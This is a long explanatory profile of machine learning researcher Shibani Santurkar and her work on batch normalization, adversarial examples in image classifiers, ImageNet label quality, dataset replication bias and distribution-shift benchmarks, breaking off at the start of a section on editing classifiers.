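# Shibani Santurkar: career and research, from IIT Bombay to OpenAI

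## Education, positions and honours

Shibani Santurkar is a machine learning researcher who trained as an electrical engineer at IIT Bombay, took a doctorate at MIT, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and then joined OpenAI. Much of her research is about how machine learning systems that score well in tests often go wrong outside them. Her best-known papers include a 2019 study of why tiny changes to an image can fool an image classifier, and a 2023 study that compares the opinions in language models' answers with those of the American public. She wrote both with colleagues.

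A few terms recur throughout this work. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers, usually over many examples, until the model's outputs are close to the right ones. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat". A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples that researchers use to score and compare models. A feature is a pattern in the input that a model uses to make its prediction, such as the shape of the cat's ears or the sofa under the cat. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model gets it wrong. A language model learns to predict text, and can then answer questions and hold conversations.

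### IIT Bombay

Santurkar's home page lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in electrical engineering from IIT Bombay but gives no dates. Her first dated work there is a pair of papers from 30 October 2014, written with Bipin Rajendran of the electrical engineering department. Both are about an artificial navigator that imitates a technique used by a worm.

The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is popular with biologists because it has only 302 neurons. It finds food partly by chemotaxis, or steering by the concentration of a chemical such as salt. One pair of neurons, the ASE pair, does much of the sensing. The left neuron responds when the concentration rises and the right one when it falls. If experimenters kill this pair with a laser, the worm largely loses the ability to steer towards salt.

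Santurkar and Rajendran (2014), in *A neural circuit for navigation inspired by C. elegans Chemotaxis*, simulated a "worm" that runs on seven spiking neurons, units that communicate through brief pulses. It has a single concentration sensor, so it can only compare the present concentration with that of a moment ago, not its left side with its right. The neuron that detects rising concentration uses a threshold that lags behind the sensor. While the concentration C is above the threshold T, the threshold rises at the rate (C − T)/τ, where τ is a fixed time constant, and the neuron responds more strongly the larger the gap C − T. It therefore fires fast on a steep slope, where the threshold cannot keep up, and its firing fades as the threshold catches up on level ground.

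The rest of the circuit is a small piece of logic:

- Two neurons register whether the concentration is above or below the target, and another two whether it is rising or falling.
- A fifth fires only when the concentration is above the target and still rising. It turns the worm 3.33 degrees clockwise.
- A sixth fires only when the concentration is below the target and still falling. It turns the worm 3.33 degrees anticlockwise.
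- The seventh fires when the worm is off target and neither gradient detector is active, in other words when the worm is lost on flat ground. It produces a random turn of up to 22.5 degrees to either side.

If none of the last three fires, the worm goes straight. It explores at 0.3 millimetres a second and slows to 0.09 when it corrects its course.

In 200 simulated runs on a plate ten centimetres square, the worm found the target concentration within 1,500 seconds in 92% of cases. It then stayed on target with an average error of about 0.6 millimolar, or 1% of the range of concentrations on the plate. With noise of up to 12 millimolar, the average error rose to 1.7 millimolar, still under 3% of the range.

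Santurkar and Rajendran (2014), in *Sub-threshold CMOS Spiking Neuron Circuit Design for Navigation Inspired by C. elegans*, report a slightly lower success rate for the same kind of test, 89.5%, compared with 21% for a Lévy forager. A Lévy forager turns at random between straight runs, most of them short and a few very long, and theorists regard this as the optimal strategy for finding randomly scattered targets without memory. The papers' main result, that the worm is about four times as likely as the forager to find the target, comes from this comparison. But the comparison favours the worm, which steers by the concentrations it crosses while the forager ignores them, so the factor of four mostly measures the benefit of sensing a gradient. A comparison with an equivalent non-spiking network is a fairer test of the spiking design, and Santurkar and Rajendran found the non-spiking network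 less efficient and more easily disrupted by noise.

In the circuit-design paper, Santurkar and Rajendran designed and simulated an analog circuit for the left-hand ASE neuron, using 63 transistors and five capacitors. The circuit operates in the sub-threshold regime, below the voltage at which a transistor fully switches on, where currents are tiny. It consumes about 185 nanowatts. That figure covers only one sensor neuron, without the extra circuitry needed to make it spike. The full seven-neuron navigator was still at the design stage.

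A follow-up paper on the same circuit, with obstacle avoidance in its title, came out at a neural networks conference in 2015, according to *Shibani Santurkar*, her entry in the dblp computer science bibliography. The worm doesn't learn; its two designers chose the strength of every connection, so one can say exactly why it turns left or right. Her later research is about networks that learn their behaviour in training, where researchers have to work out the reasons for it afterwards.

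### MIT

By 2016 Santurkar was publishing with Nir Shavit, an MIT computer scientist and one of her two doctoral advisers. dblp lists three papers by the two of them, all co-written with David Budden. The first, *Deep Tensor Convolution on Multicores*, is about speeding up convolution on processors with several cores. Convolution slides a small filter across an image and takes up much of the computing time in image-recognition networks. Santurkar is first author of the other two papers, both from 2017. One is about automatically detecting synapses, the junctions between neurons. The other, *Generative Compression*, is about compressing data with generative models, which learn to produce new data that resemble their training data.

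Santurkar's first paper with Aleksander Madry, her other adviser, appeared later in 2017 and was about generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. Madry co-wrote nearly everything she published from then until 2021. MIT's record of her thesis lists both advisers, so Shavit remained her adviser after she changed research groups.

Santurkar often worked with three other members of Madry's group, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom. Counting a draft and its published version as one, dblp lists 13 works with Tsipras, her closest collaborator, and nine each with Ilyas and Engstrom. Their joint papers cover batch normalization (a common training technique), adversarial examples, the flaws of image datasets and ways to edit what a classifier has learned. Credit for them is hard to divide, because Santurkar marks herself as an equal contributor on nine of the papers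 on her home page, with four colleagues in two cases, and the order of names on such a paper is very little guide to who did what.

She also interned at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research group, and at Vicarious, an AI and robotics company. Her home page has no dates for either internship.

Santurkar finished her doctorate in September 2021. Her thesis, *Machine Learning Beyond Accuracy* (Santurkar, 2021), begins with a criticism of benchmarks. She argues that good scores have encouraged people to apply machine learning to practical problems, but that the scores leave out a good deal and models that achieve them can be remarkably brittle.

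In the first part, Santurkar uses adversarial examples as evidence. She argues that they are a direct result of the features models rely on, not a glitch that better engineering will remove, because many of these features predict the correct label but stop doing so after a tiny change to the input. She concludes more broadly that models achieve high scores in ways that are "fundamentally misaligned" with what people imagine. People who see a high score wrongly assume that the model recognises cats roughly as they do.

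The second part of Santurkar's thesis moves from labels to features, because a model can predict the right label for the wrong reasons, which counting correct labels won't reveal. She develops tools for identifying which features a model has learned and why, and for changing them during training or after deployment. She applies these tools to routine choices in the field, such as how researchers build datasets and how they train and evaluate models, and proposes changes to each. The thesis follows the order of her papers with Madry's group, which dealt mainly with adversarial examples in 2018 and 2019 and with datasets and model editing in 2020 and 2021. It is her only long work as sole author, though most of the research in it was joint.

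### Stanford and OpenAI

Santurkar was a postdoc in computer science at Stanford with Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma. She gives no dates for the position. A grant to Stanford for her research dates from August 2021, a month before her thesis, and her papers with them appeared in 2022 and 2023.

At Stanford, her research moved from images to language. Her first Stanford paper in dblp is a controlled study of whether captions help a model learn about images. It was followed by *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a benchmarking project with 50 authors, including Tsipras, and in 2023 by a method for selecting text to train a language model. The last of the Stanford papers, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion-poll questions for comparing models' answers with the public's. She and her co-authors released it in March 2023.

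The date of her move to OpenAI is harder to establish. The company's technical report on GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, lists her as an author. But OpenAI revised the author list in later versions of the report, so her name does not prove she was at the company when GPT-4 came out, and the OpinionQA paper also dates from March 2023. *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), OpenAI's credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, does not list her. This is weak evidence either way, because those credits cover a single project in which many employees would have had no part.

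The firm evidence that Santurkar worked at OpenAI is in the credits for o1, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers and first released in September 2024. The credits list her as one of 47 core contributors to "Reasoning Research", a rank below the project's leadership and 21 foundational contributors. She most likely joined OpenAI between the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2024.

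Santurkar's credited role on OpenAI's o1 was in building the model's reasoning, though the credits do not describe what she did. She is in none of the o1 safety lists, although the subject of her earlier papers might have suggested she would be. Her absence seems meaningful because OpenAI names people twice if they did both kinds of work. Eric Wallace, for example, is listed as both a core contributor to the research and a safety lead.

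Several of her former colleagues worked on the same model. Like her, Tsipras and Hadi Salman from Madry's group are credited by OpenAI as core contributors. Also from the group, Guillaume Leclerc is credited as a contributor and Kai Xiao as a safety lead. Madry is listed under both supporting leadership and safety leadership. Shraman Ray Chaudhuri, a co-author of the convolution paper with Shavit, is listed under safety research. From her Stanford years, the credits include Yann Dubois, who worked on the caption study, and Ananya Kumar and Hongyu Ren, who worked on the 50-author evaluation. Ilyas and Engstrom are not in the credits.

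The o1 credits place her at OpenAI in 2024 but don't show where she works in 2026. Her home page describes the Stanford post in the past tense and names no later employer. Her publications don't show her current employer either, since as of February 2026 dblp listed none from after 2023.

### Fellowship, grant and talks

Santurkar became a Google PhD Fellow in 2019, while she was at MIT. Google set up the fellowships in 2009 for graduate students in computer science and related fields, and had supported about 450 of them by 2019. *Announcement of the 2019 Fellowship Awardees* (Kim, 2019) lists her among 13 new fellows in machine learning.

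Her other personal award is the early-career grant that took effect at Stanford. In August 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $330,792 over three years to the university for her research on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand adversarial examples. Tsipras received the same amount for the same period. In its notice of Tsipras's grant, Open Philanthropy describes adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety" and lists the award under potential risks from advanced AI. Santurkar's Stanford papers instead covered captions, training data and the evaluation of language models. Such a change of topic is common with early-career grants, which tend to support the researcher more than a specific project.

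Santurkar shares the remaining honours equally with her co-authors, because they were given to papers. The three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, present most accepted papers as posters and choose a small share for talks. On her home page Santurkar marks three papers as oral presentations: the batch normalization study at NeurIPS in 2018, on which she is an equal first author, and two at ICLR in 2020 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Engstrom and Ilyas led both ICLR papers. Two papers on adversarial examples had spotlights, a shorter kind of talk, at NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. A paper with Eric Wong and Madry, on a method they developed for making image classifiers easier to debug, had a long presentation at ICML in 2021.

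## Why training works and why classifiers are fragile

In two papers, Santurkar and Madry's group used experiments to test explanations that most of the field accepted. One, from 2018, is about why batch normalization speeds up training. The other, from 2019, is about adversarial examples, which many researchers regarded as a kind of malfunction.

### Batch normalization

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes its numbers from the output of the layer before. Training runs the examples through in small batches. Batch normalization adds a step after a layer. For each number y in the layer's output, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch and replaces y with

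z = γ · (y − μ)/σ + β

The fraction has mean zero and variance one. Training adjusts γ and β along with the network's other parameters, so the output can still have a different scale.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization in 2015, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". When training changes the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep adapting. Normalization fixes the mean and variance of those inputs, which should make them more stable. By 2018 most deep networks used the method and most researchers accepted this explanation, though there was little evidence for it.

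*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), whose joint first authors are Santurkar, Tsipras and Ilyas, tested whether batch normalization works by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, they added random noise after the normalization layers and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. When they added the same noise to the unnormalized network, it didn't train at all.

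Because the mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and her co-authors also defined the shift using the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment to a layer. They compared each layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers beneath it. If normalization protected layers from each other's changes, the two gradients should have been closer together in normalized networks. Instead, they were about as far apart as in networks without normalization, or further apart.

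They proposed instead that normalization smooths the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Picture the loss as a landscape in which training moves downhill. Without normalization, the landscape is full of kinks and flat stretches, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope a step further on. With normalization, the slope, or gradient, changed far less along a step, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training, so training can safely take larger steps.

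They also proved a theorem about two networks with identical weights, one of which has an added batch normalization layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one output of the preceding layer, over a batch of m examples, and let ŷ be the normalized output (y − μ)/σ. In the network with the added layer, the squared length of this gradient is at most

(γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − ⟨1, g⟩²/m − ⟨g, ŷ⟩²/m)

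where the angle brackets are inner products and 1 is a vector of ones. The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would only shift the batch's mean or stretch its spread. Normalization undoes such changes, so those parts drop out, and the loss changes less for a given step. The factor γ²/σ² could cancel this benefit if γ were much larger than σ, but Santurkar and colleagues found that σ tends to be large in practice.

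The theorem covers one added layer at one moment in training, and it doesn't prove that a smoother loss makes training faster. The evidence for that comes from three variants of the method that divide by measures of size other than σ. All three made the layers' inputs less stable than they were without normalization, but they smoothed the loss and trained about as well as batch normalization. Good training went with a smoother loss rather than more stable inputs, though none of the experiments changed smoothness alone.

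The case against internal covariate shift is thus stronger than the case for smoothness, and theorists kept looking for other explanations. By 2020 smoothness was one of several explanations, and the survey *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) lists the study alongside analyses of batch normalization as a form of regularization (which limits overfitting) and as a way to separate the length of a layer's weights from their direction.

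### Accuracy against robustness

Before 2019, researchers mostly attributed adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional data or to chance patterns in the training set. A better classifier seemed likely to be both more accurate and harder to fool.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which this is impossible. Tsipras, Santurkar and Engstrom share first authorship. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

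- The first number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. With p = 0.95, it gives the right label 95% of the time.
- Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, for example 3/√d.

Suppose d is 10,000, so that η is 0.03. Each weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can change every number by up to 0.06 can't flip x₁, but can move the mean of that average to −0.03y. A classifier that uses the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

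A better classifier would not avoid this problem. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that any classifier with standard accuracy (on unaltered inputs) of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy (under the worst allowed changes) of at most δp/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

After the attack, an input with a correct x₁ looks just like an ordinary input from the other class with a wrong x₁. Inputs with a wrong x₁ make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of the data, so it can follow x₁ on at most a fifth of these inputs. It must treat the attacked inputs that look like them the same way, so it gets at most a fifth of those right. They make up 95% of the attacked data, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

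More training data wouldn't help here, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the task was designed without any feature that is both robust and nearly perfect, and real photographs may contain such features. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs, improved standard accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported a similar trade-off across 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

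Robustness can also take more data than ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Ludwig Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. With the overlap they chose, one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. But to learn one that withstands changes of up to ε in every coordinate, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d. On CIFAR-10, a network they trained adversarially resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of new ones.

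The extra examples may not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that one part of robustness is giving the same answer before and after a small change, and a model can practise this on unlabelled images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in performance between robust and standard models.

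### Robust and non-robust features

In the artificial task, x₁ is a robust feature and the weak numbers are non-robust ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether real photographs contain both kinds. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and Engstrom share first authorship. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With labels y = ±1 and E for the average over the data:

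- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over every change δ that the adversary may make.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that second condition even with γ = 0.

Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so it gives robust features no preference. Nobody can list a photograph's features one by one, so the team used trained models as stand-ins. To make a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, they took these steps:

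1. They trained a classifier adversarially and treated the numbers in its second-to-last layer as its features.
2. For each training image, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They adjusted the pixels of the starting image until its features matched those of the original image.
4. They gave the result the original image's label.

The new images keep the features that the robust classifier uses, while anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to the label. The team then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in step 1. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images. The size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

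| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave an ordinarily trained classifier a good deal of robustness, so the training method can't be the only cause of its fragility. Adversarial training still gave far more robustness.

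In the second, more surprising experiment, the team altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong.

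They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on normal images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, classifiers reached 63.3% accuracy when trained on the random version and 43.7% when trained on the next-class version. On a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

A model can learn to recognise deer from pictures of cats that have been slightly altered and labelled "deer". The alteration leaves the cat's robust features in place, so a person still sees a cat, but it replaces the non-robust cat features with non-robust deer features. A new model can learn to associate these with the label "deer". Real deer have the same non-robust features, so the model recognises many of them, even though the robust features in its training images never indicated the right label.

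The next-class version is the harder test because its robust features consistently point to the wrong answer. A model that had learned from the shapes of the animals would label normal cats as deer. The new classifier scored only 16.2% on these shifted labels, so it had relied more on the non-robust features. The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to alter the images, and a classifier trained on those images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

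This could also explain why attacks transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model often fools others. Models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one model and use it against another. To test this, the team trained five network designs on next-class data made with a single model. The designs that learned most from these data were also fooled most often by that model's adversarial examples. This result fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

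Ilyas and his co-authors concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon": people object to these features because they can't see them, but nothing keeps a classifier from using them. They also softened the earlier claim of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness by showing that some problems have a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, even though ordinary training produces a fragile one.

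### The exchange in Distill

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the paper, and in August 2019 it published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the mislabelled-image result with their own code, so the disagreement was about how to interpret it.

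In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also add faint robust features of the new class. A simple model restricted to robust features learned enough from the random-label images to score 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so leakage accounts for some of the 63.3%. (Goh compares it with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet score.) The same method scored 6.8% on the next-class images, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%, despite being lower.

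Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that the alterations aren't needed. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new classifier trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on what the first classifier had learned, a process called distillation.

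The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who searched for alterations that fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled the target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 1.7% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled a newly trained classifier 82.5% of the time. A model trained on the mislabelled results learned nothing useful from the alterations, scoring 2.8% on normal labels and 70.8% on shifted ones. So some adversarial examples are quirks of a single model. Nakkiran argued that the search method determines which kind one finds.

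Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because useful non-robust features will remain. That claim is easier to defend than the paper's title. They also cited Nakkiran's result as support, because his alterations neither transferred between models nor taught a new model anything, as their account of transfer predicts. The same result weakens Wallace's argument, because if any labels from a trained model could pass on its knowledge, training on Nakkiran's images should have worked too.

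The exchange also exposed a weakness in the formal definition of useful, non-robust features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but replied that a model relying on such mixtures would have failed the next-class test. They left a better definition to future work.

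In one of the other two comments, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw non-robust features as one case of a wider problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns and fail when the data change. In the other, Reiichiro Nakano found that robust networks are better at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

A newer explanation attributes more of the fragility to the network itself. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features must overlap. This overlap, called superposition, does little harm on normal inputs. But an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once, and the small disturbances add up to a large error.

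In small artificial networks, the researchers found that more superposition went with greater vulnerability and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Those measurements also suggested less superposition after adversarial training, but the researchers could not change superposition directly to test whether robustness would change as a result.

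Gorton and Lewis argue that a new model can learn from the mislabelled images because the alterations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. Both accounts predict this result, so it can't be used to choose between them. Superposition would also explain the loss of accuracy, because a network that stores fewer features has less capacity.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) is closer to the view of Hendrycks and Gilmer. It attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but can fail elsewhere, and proposes that models rely on the causes of a label instead. This supports the idea that accuracy can come from fragile features, but the paper considers changes of environment, not tiny alterations by an attacker.

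### Reinforcement learning

The group also tested the standard explanation for why a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO does better than its predecessor, TRPO. That explanation was clipping, PPO's method for limiting how far one update can change the model's behaviour. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, which Engstrom and Ilyas led as equal first authors, with Santurkar third. PPO's standard code also contained nine additions, such as rescaling the rewards, that the TRPO code lacked. On a simulated hopping robot, PPO scored 2,513 with the additions and 2,142 without them, while TRPO scored 2,466 with similar additions and 2,043 without. The additions therefore raised the score by about 400 points, while the choice of algorithm changed it by less than 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*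 (2026) overstates the case in saying that PPO works just as well without clipping, since removing it lowered PPO's score on a walking task from 3,292 to 2,867. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the study for the broader point that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

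## Testing and editing what image classifiers learn

A classifier uses non-robust features because they predict the labels in its training set. From 2020, Santurkar and Madry's group looked more closely at those labels and at ways to change what a classifier has already learned.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years researchers used it to measure progress in the field. Reported error rates on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and batch normalization caught on because it improved ImageNet scores. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), joint first authors Tsipras and Santurkar and their colleagues checked how well the labels match the pictures.

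ImageNet's creators entered each class name into image search engines, so every photograph had a proposed label before anyone looked at it. Paid online workers then saw a grid of photographs with one class name and picked those that contained an object of that class, without knowing what the other classes were. A worker looking for Scotch terriers will probably accept any small terrier, unaware that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

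The team took 10,000 of ImageNet's test images, ten per class. For each image, they combined the official label with the top five predictions of ten classifiers, which gave about 14 possible labels, and had workers remove the implausible ones. Other workers then chose one label for each object they saw and identified the main object.

More than a fifth of the images, 2,156, contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the official label. For nearly 40% of all the images, workers who judged labels one at a time accepted another label at least as often as the official one. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw them side by side, so ImageNet's yes-or-no question caused some of the confusion. Some classes also overlap, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle".

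Classifiers scored about ten points lower on images with several objects, but the gap nearly vanished when the team counted the name of any object in the picture as correct. More troubling, when people disagreed with the official label about the main object, classifiers still gave that label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent. A classifier can learn that ImageNet pictures of uniforms often have the helmet's label, which raises its score but may not help with other photographs.

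The workers weren't experts, and they could choose only from the official label and the ten classifiers' guesses. They accepted the best classifiers' answers almost as often as the official labels. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that non-experts could no longer easily tell whether a higher score meant better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet's quirks. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels independently and found that recent gains were substantially smaller on these than on the official labels. They still considered ImageNet a good benchmark with the new labels.

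### A replication that made models look worse

Another way to check for overfitting to a benchmark is to collect new test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure, and classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Classifiers do better on images with a high selection frequency, which is the share of workers who say that an image shows the object in its label. The researchers had matched the two sets on this measure, so the drop was puzzling.

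*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), led by Engstrom and Ilyas with Santurkar as third author, attributed most of the drop to the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Suppose a new photograph from Flickr and an old one from ImageNet both score 75%. Most Flickr candidates are poor matches for their labels, so the new photograph's true frequency is probably lower than 75%. ImageNet's creators had already removed the poor matches, so the old photograph's true frequency is probably higher.

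Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and discard any that ever land tails, the coins left in both piles have identical records. But in the next ten flips, the fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

They also worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Let the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Let ImageNet's follow the same distribution with α + 1 in place of α. With n workers per image, the distribution in the new test set is

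n/(n + α + β) · (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · (the Flickr distribution)

If α and β are both 2 and n is 10, the unfiltered Flickr distribution has a weight of 4/14, or 29%. Adding workers reduces this weight but never brings it to zero.

The researchers then measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. Both averages rose, perhaps because the new study screened its workers, but the average for ImageNet-v2 was now clearly lower than the one for ImageNet.

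The average drop in accuracy had been 11.7 points. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced it to 5.7, and the jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, reduced it to 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave a final estimate of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, which is about 30% of the original drop. The final estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the simplest adjustment removed about half the drop.

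The correction also weakened the evidence that researchers had not been overfitting to the old ImageNet set. In the original results, each point gained on that set went with a gain of 1.13 points on the new one. After correction the figure was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it was no longer clearly above one.

### BREEDS

Recht and colleagues wanted new images as similar as possible to the old ones. In practice, classifiers are also used on kinds of objects that were missing from their training images. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2020) presented a way to test classifiers under this kind of shift without collecting new photographs.

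Santurkar and her co-authors grouped ImageNet's classes into broader categories, then divided the classes in each category between the training set and the test set. In one task, the classifier trains on bloodhounds and Pekinese, both labelled "dog", and is tested on whether it recognises a Great Pyrenees and a papillon as dogs. The task's sixteen other categories, such as bears and crabs, are split the same way.

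ImageNet's classes already belong to a hierarchy, WordNet, which groups words by meaning. For example, it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. The researchers therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that the objects in each category look similar and categories at the same level are about equally broad.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50, a common network design. The number in each task's name is the number of categories.

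| Task | Subtypes seen in training | New subtypes | New subtypes, adversarial training | New subtypes, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 76.6 |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on the new subtypes. Adversarial training changed the result by less than a point on three tasks and made it worse on the fourth. Blanking out random blocks of the training images helped by at most 1.4 points in tests on smaller networks. Adding random noise or repainting the images to make texture less useful lowered accuracy on the new subtypes by about 7 to 16 points.

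People handled new subtypes much better than classifiers did. Workers saw example images from two unnamed categories and sorted images of new subtypes between them, with only a small loss of accuracy. On the same two-way task, the best classifier was more accurate than the workers on familiar subtypes but less accurate on new ones. The comparison favours people, who have seen many kinds of dog before and can guess what the category is, but it shows that the new subtypes are recognisable.

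A network's final layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. As the last column of the table shows, retraining only this layer on the new subtypes recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in every task. The earlier layers had therefore already learned many useful features, and much of the error probably came from how the final layer weighted them. Retraining requires labelled images of the new subtypes, so it can't prepare a classifier for subtypes it hasn't seen.

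The final layer is hard to inspect because it can use thousands of features for each class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) replaced it with a sparse layer that uses only 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet, which lowered accuracy by about two points. In a user study, people saw pictures of five features for an unnamed class and guessed which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

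### Editing a classifier

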